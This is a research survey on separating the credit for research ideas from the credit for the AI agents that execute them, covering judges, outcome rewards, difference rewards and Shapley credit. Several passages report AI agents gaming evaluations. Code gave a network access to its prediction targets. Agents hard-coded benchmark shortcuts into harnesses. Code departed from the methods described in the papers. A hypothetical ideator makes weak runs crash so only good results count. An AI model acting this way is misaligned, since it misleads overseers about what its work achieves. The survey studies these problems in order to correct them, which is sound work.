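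A more capable executor can also introduce a new error by making weak ideas score well. In an invented example, a good idea gains 1.0 point when it works and a worthless idea gains nothing. Each score includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A weak executor gets the good idea to work 40% of the time, and strong executors do so 95% of the time. One of the strong executors also uses its own methods to improve any disappointing program until it gains about 0.9.

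| Executor | Average score, good idea | Average score, worthless idea | How often the worthless idea wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.40 | 0.00 | 33% |
| Strong, follows the specification | 0.95 | 0.00 | 10% |
| Strong, rescues disappointing programs | about 1.0 | 0.90 | 45% |

The executor that rescues programs produces the best results, so a team that only wants a working method should choose it. But it is the worst executor for comparing ideas. Both ideas would receive nearly the same reward, so a team that wants to train an ideator should not use it.

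AI agents sometimes replace the method they are supposed to test. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports 95 mismatches between the described method and the code in 25 AI-written papers. Some programs used a different class of algorithm from the one in the paper, and at least one ran the version that the paper described as rejected. These cases don't show that substitution usually makes a weak idea look good.

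AIM's executor can do this because it can revise its program repeatedly after seeing the score, up to 12 times per idea in one set-up. An auditor then checks whether the final code still matches the idea. If it doesn't, the auditor rewrites the idea to describe the code and credits the score to the new version. On the one task where Choi and colleagues (not the group that compared optimizers) removed the auditor, the score fell from 90.5 to 87.6. The auditor also catches cheating, so the fall isn't entirely due to mismatched ideas. Rewriting the idea makes sense in a search for good methods, but it doesn't provide a reward for training, because the ideator never proposed the version that earned the score.

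The evidence on tuning is more mixed. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), an agent called AIDE received extra guidance on how to tune its settings, and its scores improved on 7 of 9 data-science competitions, mostly those where it had been doing badly. How an executor tunes can therefore change a result considerably.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) found less benefit from tuning. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with full freedom to change the method against the same model allowed only to tune settings, on the same budget. Tuning alone achieved a small fraction of the free agent's gain. On the Mars-Bench benchmark, the free agent gained 46.4 and the restricted one 4.3, because the free agent had replaced the main network. Ten of the study's twenty starting points were already tuned, which left less for tuning to improve.

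That result makes it less likely that a strong executor could turn most weak ideas into winners by tuning alone. But it also shows how much an executor can add if it is free to change the method. If a team asked such an agent to test a minor idea and the agent also replaced the network, the score would mostly measure the effect of the new network.

The evidence clearly shows that better executors cause fewer failures. It also shows that executors can improve a result through tuning or by changing the method, and greater coding skill does not prevent this. No one knows how often this reverses a comparison between ideas, because no one has given the same weak and strong ideas to executors of increasing ability and checked the rankings. In rTaste, 18% of one model's programs and 3% of another's were unsound, which suggests that even two of the strongest current models are not yet interchangeable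 as executors.

A laboratory can reduce the risk of rescuing a weak idea by forbidding changes to the method, as TasteVal does, and by giving each idea a fixed number of tuning trials. However, the limit on tuning still underrates good ideas that are hard to tune.

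## Judges that read the idea without running it

If a judge reads only a description of an idea, a bug or a bad learning rate can't directly lower the idea's score. The judge can also score thousands of ideas, because none of them has to be implemented. But it usually learns what a good idea looks like from labels, such as the journal that published a study or the benchmark score that a method reached. These labels come from finished work, so errors in execution can still affect the judge through its training.

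### Dividing the blame in economics

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) used such a judge to study why AI-written economics papers lose to human ones. A University of Zurich project had produced 912 papers without human help. Li compared them with 41 from two leading journals, the American Economic Review and the American Economic Journal: Economic Policy. When a language model compared the papers in pairs, the human ones won about 83% of the time.

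Li gave every paper an idea score and an execution score. For the idea score, a language model summarized the abstract and introduction in 120–150 words, covering the phenomenon, the gap in knowledge, the question, the research design and the claimed contribution. Two specially trained models then read this summary, and each gave the probability that it belonged in the top of four tiers. The idea score is the average of the two probabilities. For the execution score, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read the full paper and rated six aspects from 1 to 5, including the data, the statistics and the writing.

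| Score | AI papers | Human papers | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea (probability of top tier) | 16.5% | 47.1% | 2.23 |
| Execution (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 4.38 | 0.90 |

Li attributes 71% of the quality gap to ideas and 29% to execution. These shares come from adding the two gaps in the last column:

idea share = 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90) = 71%

Li calls this a variance decomposition, but a variance decomposition would require a measure of overall quality and an estimate of how much each component contributes to it. Adding the gaps assumes that one standard deviation of idea score counts as much as one of execution score. Squaring the gaps first, which is closer to how variances add, would give 86% and 14%.

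Li also reports how strongly each score correlates with a paper's rank in the pairwise comparisons: 0.398 for execution and 0.216 for ideas. Weighting each gap by its correlation would give ideas about 57% and execution 43%. This alternative is rough, and it may favour execution because the same Gemini model ranked the papers and scored their execution.

Measurement noise also affects the split, because random error widens the spread of scores and so shrinks a gap measured in standard deviations. Li averaged two models' scores for the idea, which gave a larger gap than either model alone, but used only one model for execution. If half the variance in the execution scores were random error, removing it would raise the execution gap to 1.27 and lower the idea share to 64%.

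The line between idea and execution is also debatable. The research design appears in the idea summary and counts for a quarter of the execution score. Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in places with and without a new policy, is the main design in 74% of the AI papers but only 24% of the human ones. If the AI systems often choose it where another design would suit the question better, this weakness could lower both scores. The largest execution gap, 1.43 standard deviations, is in explaining why an effect occurs and how far it generalises, which many economists would call part of the idea.

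### What a journal label contains

The idea judge comes from Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They sorted journals into four tiers in each of eight fields, had a language model summarise published articles, and trained smaller models to predict the tier from the summary. The best judge in each field had an accuracy between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology), compared with 25% for guessing, so the judges clearly learned something about what journals publish. In management, the best judge scored 59.2%, while a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6%.

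However, journals do not select on ideas alone. Gong and colleagues say that execution, writing, the choice of reviewers and editors' discretion all affect where a paper appears. They treat these influences as noise that limits every judge's accuracy equally, which is reasonable if the influences are unrelated to the content of the summary. But if well-funded teams tend to run large field experiments and also do more careful analysis, a judge would learn to rate any summary that mentions a field experiment more highly, partly because such teams execute their work well.

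The summaries can also reveal how a study turned out, because authors write abstracts and introductions after seeing their results. The summarising model was instructed to omit results but keep the claimed contribution. One published example summarises a study of how employers view job applicants who list video gaming on their CVs. It ends with the claim that the study highlights "actual hiring biases", which gives away the finding and could not have appeared in a proposal written before the study.

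Small judges seem to depend heavily on how a summary frames the idea. When Gong and colleagues shortened the management summaries to 40–60 words, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3% for their GPT-4.1-nano judge, but only from 55.0% to 49.2% for the larger GPT-4.1 judge. One of the two models behind Li's idea score is a version of GPT-4.1-nano. Li also says both models were trained mainly on management research and received new instructions for economics. In Gong and colleagues' tests, small judges trained on management averaged only 32–33% accuracy in other fields.

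The instructions for Li's judge place the American Economic Review in the top tier and the other journal in the second. Only 9 of the 41 human papers came from the Review, but the GPT-4.1-nano judge put 30 in the top tier. By those instructions, it overrated at least 21.

The comparison also has a selection problem, because the human papers had already passed review at leading journals, while the AI papers were everything the project had produced. A judge trained to recognise what leading journals publish would probably find a large gap between those papers and any unselected group, including ordinary human drafts.

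### Why a low correlation is weak support

Li argues that the two scores measure separate things because their correlation across all 953 papers is only 0.098. But a score made of random numbers would also have almost no correlation with execution, so the low correlation shows that the two scores differ but not what either one measures.

A very low correlation is slightly worrying here. Human papers score higher on both measures, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.07, so the correlation within each group must be only about 0.03. Two accurate measures should probably agree more than that, since the research design counts towards both scores.

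A better test would keep the idea fixed while the execution varies. Several teams could carry out the same proposal, and the judge could score the idea and the execution from summaries of their finished papers. A valid idea score would stay roughly the same while the execution score changed. The randomised trial described earlier offers a simpler check, because each project has both a proposal and a finished paper. If the judge gave higher idea scores to projects with successful experiments when it read summaries of the papers, but not when it read summaries of the proposals, the results would be influencing the idea score.

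Li's results suggest that the AI papers' questions look less like those in leading journals, since both judges found a large gap. But the 71% figure depends too much on arbitrary choices to be a useful estimate of how much the ideas matter.

### Judges trained on experimental results

Experimental results are a more direct label than journal tiers because they show whether a method worked. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that re-tested optimizers, trained a judge on such results in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The judge reads a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, then predicts which idea will perform better.

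The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas to pick the one that won on more benchmarks, and let it search earlier papers. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, because different papers often use different settings or data preparation. The team used only pairs compared on at least three benchmarks and dropped ties. At least one idea in every test pair was published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same idea when the two descriptions swapped places.

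| Test | Pairs | Trained judge | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | 1,585 | 77.0% | 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without this training |
| Difficult published ideas in language processing | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts |
| Unpublished ideas, each against its baseline | 33 | 63.6% | None |

The first result is strong evidence that the judge can predict published comparisons. The others are much less certain. On the difficult pairs, the judge was right 29 times and the experts 22 times. On the unpublished ideas, it was right on 21 of 33 (95% interval about 47% to 78%), so it may have done no better than guessing. Those 33 results also depend on how the researchers carried out the ideas.

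Wen and colleagues checked whether the judge relied on superficial cues. If it preferred longer descriptions, for example, it would do badly when the shorter one won. They found a slight bias towards length but little sensitivity to which idea was newer. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea made little difference. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible cues, of which 289 were suitable for testing. On average, the judge was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had the cue and 68.5% when it didn't. For 34 cues, including some related to complexity and specialisation, accuracy was below 62% when the winning idea lacked the cue.

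No single cue explains the judge's accuracy. But all these tests use the papers' own results as the correct answers, so they can't detect bias in those results. Even when both ideas come from the same paper, authors tend to tune their own method more than the baseline.

Suppose 100 pairs each contain a proposed method and a baseline. The proposed method is really better in 60 pairs, but extra tuning makes it win in 90. A judge that recognises the proposed method and always chooses it will agree with 90 labels but be right about only 60 pairs. A perfect judge of ideas will agree with only 70 labels, so it will score much lower on this test than the biased judge.

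The recency test is some evidence against such an extreme bias, because the proposed method is normally the newer one and the judge did about as well when the older idea won. A more direct check would test the judge on comparisons that other researchers had re-run with equal tuning.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) took its labels from public leaderboards, so the ideas in a pair could come from different papers. One method may win because it used a larger model or more computing. A small model trained on these pairs scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Other versions scored 67.5% on Wen's pairs, below the 77.0% of Wen's own judge, and 49.1% on leaderboards outside language processing. An answer again counted only if it was the same in both orders, so guessing independently in each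 order would score 25%.

All but one of the versions that Mule and colleagues trained favoured newer ideas when the gap in performance was largest. One version often justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues suspect an imbalance in the data and point out that recent ideas are often stronger. That may be true, but recent leaderboard entries also tend to use stronger starting models and more computing power, so a judge can learn to prefer them without learning which ideas are better.

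### Predictions by current models

Current models can make useful predictions without special training. Bansal and colleagues asked five of them how much each of 269 ideas would change the score of an existing program. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the actual outcomes explain. R² was 0.49 for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.13 for the worst, Kimi K3. Under a simple normal model, picking the idea that Opus ranks highest would achieve about 70% (the square root of 0.49) of the gain from picking the best idea. But R² varied between tasks, from 0.94 for detecting toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

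Opus correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas. Half of the ideas were meant to do harm, so direction was probably easier to predict than it would be for ideas that were all meant to help.

In the main test, the models saw the changed code as well as the idea. When they saw only the idea, R² fell for the three strongest models, but mostly within the margin of error. Much of their predictive accuracy therefore seems to come from the idea's description. This fits the earlier finding that, in this kind of task, two executors usually got similar results from the same idea.

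Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For every 1σ of actual change, Opus's prediction moved by only 0.61σ, where σ is again the standard deviation of the actual changes on a task. But any imperfect predictor will tend to show this pattern, and random execution error would exaggerate it. A laboratory using the predictions needs to know how much the outcome moves for each unit of predicted change. Dividing R² by the slope (0.49/0.61) shows that when Opus predicts a gain of 1σ, the actual gain should average about 0.8σ, so its predictions are somewhat too optimistic.

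No judge can predict random variation between runs, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimated how much error this causes. They asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments. The models saw the task, the description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments and scores from the same run. The team divided each error by the run's usual change in score between experiments. Predicting that each score will equal the previous one gives an average error of 0.608. By re-running experiments with new seeds, the team estimated that the lowest possible error is 0.211. Models have closed about half of this gap, which implies an error of about 0.41.

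The floor of 0.211 leaves out variation between programs. If programs for the same description vary as much as seeds do, and both follow a normal distribution, the floor rises to about 0.211 × √2, or 0.30. The models would then have closed about 64% of the possible distance. In Ning and colleagues' audit, programs varied more than twice as much as seeds. The same ratio here would put the floor at about 0.5, above the error that models have already reached, so TasteVal's programs probably vary less than that relative to seeds.

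The test also excludes experiments that the Coder failed to implement, so a difficult idea that never ran can't count against a prediction, though silent bugs can still affect the scores. Because the models saw earlier results from the same Coder, they could adjust to its strengths and weaknesses. The test therefore measures how well models predict this particular executor's results. This is useful for planning that executor's next experiment but is weaker evidence of what another executor would achieve.

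### Predictors that read the program

Other predictors compare finished programs. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks and formed 18,438 pairs from them. Given both programs in a pair and a written report on the data, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the one with the better score 61.5% of the time. In a separate analysis, accuracy was 56.7% without the report and 61.3% with it. Their agent, FOREAGENT, discards programs it predicts will be weak before running them, and reached good solutions about six times as fast as the standard agent.

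This avoids the confound because the predictor reads the same program that produced the score. If a bug lowers the score, the bug is in the text, and a good predictor should notice it. But this also means that high accuracy is not evidence that the predictor can judge ideas. DeepSeek was right 62.8% of the time when the two programs used different algorithms, and 60.7% of the time when they used the same algorithm, where knowing which algorithms are better would not help. Much of its skill must therefore come from other details in the programs, some of which may be small ideas themselves.

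Bansal and colleagues cite two more systems, DSWorld and WMRL, that use predicted scores in place of real runs. An accurate prediction of one program's score removes the need to run it. But if that prediction were used to reward the idea behind the program, it would still depend on how well the idea was implemented, as a real score does.

### When many noisy results are enough

A judge trained to minimise its squared error learns the average result for each description. In the notation of the theory section, with enough data it approaches

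f(text) = E[Y | text] = E[g + a + b − d | text]

The implementation effect m and the seed effect r average out because each has a mean of zero for any idea. This works even if nobody implements the same idea twice, because the judge can pool similar ideas. Suppose 100 ideas are variants of one change, and each result has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.04 points. The group's average then has a standard error of about 0.10 points. But the judge may not learn which of the 100 variants is best.

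Gong and colleagues rely on this kind of averaging. They left labelled examples out of their prompts for untrained models because a few examples would carry errors from execution and writing, but they trained their own judges on thousands of the same labels. That makes sense for errors unrelated to the summary, which tend to cancel in a large sample.

The interaction b and the tuning shortfall d remain if the description helps to predict them. For example, if the executor often fails with ideas that need custom low-level code, the judge will learn to mark down new ideas of this kind. It will keep doing so after a better executor replaces the old one, unless someone retrains the judge.

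Labels from a crossed design, in which many executors each work on a wide range of ideas, would reduce this bias, but published research rarely provides them. The judge could also receive the executor's identity and the tuning budget as inputs. It could learn their effects separately only if similar ideas appear with different executors and budgets.

Papers rarely present a failed idea as their main proposal, so training a judge on them provides few such examples. Kanke avoided this problem in rTaste by having the executors attempt every proposal, however low its author had ranked it. rTaste's 415 experiments are too few to train a judge, but a larger dataset built the same way would be a better source of labels than published papers.

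Accuracy alone can't show whether a judge has averaged out the label errors or learned them. If 15% of the labels in a set of pairs are wrong at random, a judge that agrees with 77% of the labels is actually correct about 89% of the time. If the wrong labels consistently favour one type of idea, its true accuracy could be well below 77%. A laboratory could test for this by choosing ideas that the judge rates poorly and that are hard to program, then having several strong executors implement and tune them carefully. If these ideas do much better than the judge predicted, it has learned the original executor's weaknesses.

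Using the judge's scores as a reward adds another risk, because an ideator would learn which descriptions the judge overrates. It might make ideas sound more specialised, or reframe them without changing the method. It is safer to use the judge to choose which ideas to run first and base the reward on the measured results. But if the laboratory runs only the ideas that the judge rates highly, it will never find the good ideas the judge wrongly rejected, so it should also run a random sample of the rejected ones.

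## Training on execution results, and ways to credit the idea

In January 2026, Si and colleagues published the outcome-reward study introduced in the first section. Its full results show which faults a better credit-assignment method would have to correct.

### An automated laboratory for ideas

Si and colleagues built an executor with three parts. An implementer uses a language model to turn each idea into changes to existing code. If the changes don't fit the file, the model can revise them up to twice. A scheduler then finds free processors, and a worker runs the experiment. If the program crashes, the worker stops and nobody repairs the code. Some failures are therefore first-draft bugs, which a current coding agent would probably fix.

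Ideas for the mathematics task change how GRPO trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The score is the highest accuracy the model reaches on validation problems within a fixed training time. Ideas for the second task change how a small language model learns to predict web text in 25 minutes on eight processors, and the reward is 1/loss. During early development, some ideas changed the network in ways that gave it access to the words it was supposed to predict, so the team froze the evaluation code.

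When Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded its own language-modelling ideas, 90% of them ran, compared with 78% when GPT-5 coded them. This gap is smaller than the one for its mathematics ideas (84% against 42%) described in the first section.

The team first used the scores to guide an evolutionary search, which changes no model's weights. In each round, a model proposed 50 ideas for mathematics or 80 for language modelling. Some combined earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the rest had to be new. Sonnet reached 69.4% on mathematics by the second round and then stalled, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving, and its best language-modelling recipe cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. People competing on that problem had already reached 2.1 minutes.

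A language model sorted the ideas into settings ideas, which only change existing options, and algorithmic ideas, which need new code. The mathematics scores in the table are accuracies, and the language-modelling scores are losses, where lower is better.

| Task and model | Share of settings ideas | Settings, average | Settings, best | Algorithmic, average | Algorithmic, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
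| Mathematics, GPT-5 | 5.0% | 45.0% | 50.2% | 44.5% | 60.0% |
| Mathematics, Sonnet | 41.1% | 48.4% | 69.4% | 45.0% | 67.4% |
| Mathematics, Opus | 3.7% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 46.5% | 61.6% |
| Language modelling, GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Language modelling, Sonnet | 31.3% | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Language modelling, Opus | 8.7% | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

Algorithmic ideas produced most of the best results. On language modelling, however, their average loss was worse than both the average for settings ideas and the baseline of 3.255. A reward based on average performance will therefore tend to favour settings changes on that task.

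This division doesn't separate ideas from tuning. The simplified learning rule behind Sonnet's 69.4% counts as a settings idea because the original code already had an option for it. Opus's best algorithmic idea changed the network's structure, but also the learning rate, the weight decay and several other settings.

### Why the average rose and the best did not

The team used reinforcement learning to train a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, to generate ideas. At each step it proposed 256 ideas for mathematics or 128 for language modelling, and GRPO made the ideas with above-average rewards more likely. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in 40 steps on mathematics, and from 0.194 to 0.246 in 68 steps on language modelling. The highest reward in each batch fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

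Two simple ideas made up 51 of the first 128 language modelling proposals and 119 of the last 128. One replaces the network's normalisation formula with a similar one, and the other averages the model's weights over recent training steps.

Failed runs earned zero, so the average reward is the share of ideas that ran successfully multiplied by the average reward of those ideas. A higher completion rate alone could therefore produce the whole rise in average reward. The table illustrates this by assuming that the reward for working runs stays constant throughout training. The assumed reward is close to the search averages for mathematics and equal to the baseline for language modelling.

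| Task | Assumed reward of a working run | Share that would have to run at the start | Share that would have to run at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.450 | 56% | 76% |
| Language modelling | 0.307 | 63% | 80% |

These completion rates are hypothetical. Si and colleagues plot completion only for the ideas with the longest and shortest reasoning, over the first 20 steps. Ideas that followed long reasoning ran to completion less often, and the ideator's reasoning became much shorter during training, which fits the illustration. According to the appendix, runs usually failed because an idea needed complicated changes or software the system lacked. The appendix doesn't give an overall completion rate, so it can't confirm the explanation.

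The ideator may also have learned to avoid harmful ideas. If 80% of the language-modelling ideas had run throughout training, the same rise would mean that the typical loss of working runs fell from about 4.1 to the baseline's 3.25. Neither explanation requires any idea to beat the baseline. Even after training, both averages were below what an idea with no effect would earn if it always ran (0.48 on mathematics and 0.307 on language modelling).

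Si and colleagues also describe the language-modelling result as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. Those figures are the reciprocals of the average rewards, which include failed runs, so they don't show how much the working programs improved.

This outcome is unsurprising given the scale of the language-modelling reward. The baseline receives 0.307, and the best recipe from the search receives 0.318. Getting an idea to run at all therefore raises the reward about 27 times as much as going from the baseline to the best known result. At the start of training, when the average reward was 0.194, even an idea that ruined the model, leaving it with a loss of 5.0, would have received 0.200, so training would have made that idea more likely.

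Two proposals from the search show what such a reward can miss. One, from Opus, was to mix each word's representation with those of the previous two or three words, which Si and colleagues compare to a recently published method called the canon layer. The executor failed to run it, so it scored zero. The other, from Sonnet, was to reward varied answers to the same question, which is also much like a recent paper. Its program scored 19.2%, far below the baseline. These scores are poor evidence against either idea, though resembling a published method doesn't prove that either was good.

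The team tried three remedies on the mathematics task and stopped each one early. Showing the ideator results from the previous step made no clear difference. A bonus for length kept the ideator's reasoning long, but the total reward stopped rising. A penalty for repeating the wording of earlier ideas kept the wording varied but did not make the reward rise faster.

### Fix the objective or fix the executor

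This evidence can be read in two ways. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked eight models to choose the next step for a research project, given a summary of its results. One summary describes Si and colleagues' findings. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to fix the learning objective, because more than 90% of ideas already ran. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to improve the executor, because complex ideas ran less often and training had shifted to simple ones.

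The test counts the better executor as Si and colleagues' choice, but they recommended both. Opus's argument also relies on a favourable figure, the 90% from Claude models coding their own language-modelling ideas. GPT-5, by contrast, failed to run most of Sonnet's mathematics ideas.

The best evidence for changing the objective comes from a system that runs no programs during training. *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to propose ideas, using the histories of software projects. The reward came from a verifier, a second model that predicts whether a proposed change will help, so an idea could not lose reward because its code crashed. The ideas still narrowed to a few families of methods. As the verifier's accuracy at ranking pairs of ideas rose from 55% to 67% to 83%, the share of the most common family rose from 49.1% to 58.8% to 62.5%.

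A more accurate reward therefore made the narrowing worse. The verifier was trained on past engineering results, so it may have given higher scores to changes that were easy to make, but crashes can't fully explain the narrowing. Zou and colleagues also found that measures of variety in wording changed by only 2–8% during training, while measures of variety in methods changed by 18–29%. This may be why Si and colleagues' penalty for repeated wording had so little effect.

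Zou and colleagues correct the reward by method family:

corrected reward = reward − β · s · φ

Here φ is how many standard deviations the family's average reward is above that of other families, s is the spread of rewards in the current batch, and β sets the strength of the correction. The best idea from each family in the batch keeps its full reward. In an industrial test, one of the ideator's top three ideas succeeded 83% of the time with this correction and 79% without it.

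A family may score well because its ideas are easy for the executor or because they are better. The correction subtracts the family's average, which removes both advantages, so it is more useful for continuing to explore than for measuring ideas.

### What a failed run should earn

The simplest change to Si and colleagues' reward is to leave out failed runs. In an invented example on the mathematics task, a bold idea reaches 0.60 but runs only 42% of the time, while a modest idea reaches 0.54 and runs 95% of the time.

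| Treatment of failed runs | Average reward, bold idea | Average reward, modest idea |
|---|---|---|
| Score zero | 0.252 | 0.513 |
| Score the baseline's 0.48 | 0.530 | 0.537 |
| Leave out | 0.600 | 0.540 |

Leaving failed runs out of the average removes the penalty for crashes, but it also removes the incentive to propose ideas that can be run, because an incoherent idea that always crashes never counts against the ideator. The average may also come from a few programs that implemented an easy reading of the idea. An ideator could exploit the rule by requiring the program to stop with an error whenever accuracy is low, so that only good results count.

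Giving failures the baseline's score is a reasonable compromise. An idea's average reward above the baseline is then its gain multiplied by its chance of running, so a useful idea always scores higher on average than one that does nothing. Difficult ideas still get less credit than they deserve, and the ideator isn't penalized for hopeless ones.

### Repeated programs, equal tuning and faithful code

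Writing several programs for each idea and averaging their scores reduces the luck of a single implementation, as the repeated-implementation audit measured. It is less useful in training than in choosing between a few ideas. Suppose a training step can afford N runs and uses k programs per idea. If the ideas' average scores vary by V and programs for the same idea vary by W, the variance of the batch average is

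(k · V + W) / N

This is smallest at k = 1, with one program per idea. Unless writing ideas takes substantial resources, a laboratory learns more by trying a new idea than by repeating an old one, because training already averages over thousands of ideas. Repeating an idea also does not correct for the executor's consistent weaknesses. Si and colleagues' language-modelling run used up to 1,024 processors at once, so running five programs per idea would have required up to 5,120 processors or five times as long.

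Equal tuning corrects a different error, which is crediting an idea for gains that came from other changes. One of Sonnet's ideas gives a model a "mathematical working memory", a running list of facts from earlier problems. The program that implemented it scored 58.0%, 10 points above the baseline, but it also raised the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 and switched to the simplified learning rule. Sonnet reached 69.4% with that rule and careful tuning, without any memory, so the memory may have contributed nothing or even lowered the score. A fair reward would compare the program with a baseline that uses the same rule and has had as many tuning trials.

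Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, apply this reasoning to harnesses, the prompts, tools and code around a model whose weights stay fixed. AI agents can rewrite a harness repeatedly to raise its score on a benchmark. The team splits the resulting gain into three parts:

- extra computing = original harness with a matched computing budget − original harness
- overfitting = new harness − new harness with its benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled
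- remainder = new harness without shortcuts − original harness with the matched budget

Among 21 cases with a significant gain, overfitting explained 54% of the gain on average, and extra computing explained 14%. One new harness solved every task in a simulated household without calling the language model, because an agent had written the benchmark's patterns into the code. Ding and colleagues treat the remaining gain as an upper limit on the real improvement, since they may have missed some shortcuts.

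A research reward could use the same comparisons, but each one requires more runs and a decision about what counts as equal tuning. Giving each idea the same number of trials still favours ideas with few settings to tune, as the re-run comparisons showed.

Rewarding an idea only when the code implements it faithfully stops an ideator from earning credit for a method that the executor substituted. The scoring rule for unfaithful programs matters as much as the rule for crashes. If unfaithful programs score zero, ideas that are hard to program lose reward. The reward also has the weaknesses of fidelity scores described in the section on audits.

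It would be fairer to penalize the executor only for its own mistakes. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of AI agents. Its system, FloWright, uses the record of a run to find which steps caused a failure, then reduces each agent's reward by the fraction of that agent's steps that were at fault. In research, this would lower the ideator's reward for a contradictory specification and the executor's reward for a missing file. This works for visible failures, but a program that runs normally and scores badly has no failed step, so the method can't distinguish a silent bug from a weak idea.

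### Subtracting what the executor achieves without the idea

Researchers who train teams of agents have long faced the same problem, because a team's score doesn't show what each member contributed. Suppose a lab tests an old idea and a new one with a weak and a strong executor. The scores are invented.

| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| Old idea | 50 | 55 |
| New idea | 49 | 60 |

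A difference reward is the team's score minus the score it would have had if one member had taken a default action. With the old idea as the default, the new idea earns 49 − 50 = −1 with the weak executor and 60 − 55 = +5 with the strong one. If the laboratory compared raw scores after giving the old idea to the strong executor and the new one to the weak, the new idea would appear 6 points worse (49 against 55). The difference reward removes this error because it compares both ideas with the same executor.

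Subtraction doesn't remove the interaction between idea and executor. The new idea is worth −1 or +5 depending on who carries it out, and subtraction gives the correct value for each executor but no value for the idea alone.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) note in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that each difference reward needs an extra simulation, and that it is often unclear what the default action should be. In research, the default could be the untouched baseline code, an older idea, or whatever the executor achieves in the same time without an idea. With the strong executor, the new idea appears to be worth 12 points if the default is the untouched code, which scores 48, but only 5 if the default is the old idea, with which that executor scores 55.

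Foerster and colleagues avoid choosing a default in their method, COMA. A second model, the critic, learns to predict the team's score Q for any combination of actions. Applied to an ideator, COMA's reward signal would be

A = Q(idea, executor) − Σ π(other idea) · Q(other idea, executor)

The sum runs over all the ideas the ideator could have proposed, including the chosen one, and π is the probability of each. An idea gets credit only for beating the ideator's average proposal under the same executor. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting this average doesn't bias training because it doesn't depend on which action the agent chose.

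GRPO already does something very similar to difference rewards, because it compares each idea's score with the batch average. In Si and colleagues' study, the same executor coded the whole batch, so this comparison cancelled out the executor's overall strength, but the ideas still collapsed. Subtracting the same number from every score in a batch can't change the order of the ideas. Difference rewards would help a laboratory that uses several executors or tasks, but they can't correct an executor that handles simple ideas better than complex ones.

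### Dividing the gain by Shapley's rule

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's gain among its members. His method adds the members one at a time, records how much each raises the total, and averages these increases over every possible order. Replacing the old idea and weak executor with the new idea and strong executor raises the score from 50 to 60.

| Order | Credit to the idea | Credit to the executor |
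|---|---|---|
| New idea first, then strong executor | 49 − 50 = −1 | 60 − 49 = 11 |
| Strong executor first, then new idea | 60 − 55 = 5 | 55 − 50 = 5 |
| Average | 2 | 8 |

The two averages sum to the full gain of 10. Together, the idea and the executor add 6 points more than their separate effects combined, and Shapley's rule credits half of that to each.

Research reports often credit each change with the gain it added when it was made, even though that gain can depend on the order of the changes. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that raised accuracy on an image task by 26.9 percentage points through a series of changes, and credits 79.5% of the gain to the first one. That share is accurate for the order the agent followed but may overstate the first change's contribution. If two changes would each add 20 points alone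 and 22 together, the one made first gets credit for 20 and the other for 2. Shapley's rule corrects this by averaging over both orders, which gives each change 11.

However, neither executor would gain the 2 points that the rule credits to the new idea. A laboratory that will use the strong executor should expect a gain of 5 points, and one that has only the weak executor should keep the old idea. The credit also depends on which executors are included. If the weak executor scored 40 with the new idea instead of 49, the credit would fall to (−10 + 5)/2 = −2.5, even though the strong executor's scores stayed the same.

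The number of tests also doubles with each added part, so two parts need four combinations and ten need 1,024. For an ideator, the old idea's scores can serve as a shared reference, so each new idea needs one run per executor. This is feasible, but it amounts to averaging an idea's gain over executors, and the laboratory still has to decide which executors matter.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists both Shapley-based and counterfactual methods for teams of language models. The survey would class an idea that one model passes to another as a message. Only one of the 84 works it covers explicitly estimates how the outcome would have changed with a different message.

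### When an extra signal belongs in the reward

A laboratory could add many signals to the score, such as error logs, fidelity ratings and the executor's past record. Employers face a similar choice when they set pay. In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström proved that an employer can improve a contract by using an extra signal if and only if it provides information about the worker's action that the measured result doesn't. This is called the informativeness principle.

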